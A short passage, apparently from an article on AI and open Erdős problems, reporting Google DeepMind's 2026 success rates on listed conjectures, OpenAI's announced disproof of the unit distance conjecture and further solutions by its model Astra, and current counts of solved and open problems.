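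Two studies by Google DeepMind teams also report how many problems they started with. In January 2026, one team used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that the catalogue listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, it solved four, or 0.6 percent, and found forgotten solutions to nine more, which brings the share to 1.9 percent. In May, another team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Comparing the two studies' results does not give a clean measure of progress, because the second team considered only problems that people had already written in formal logic.

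Tao's remark about easy problems was soon out of date. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August, it announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved three more Erdős problems. In August, the catalogue listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. The same month, the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, said he had stopped trying to solve them.
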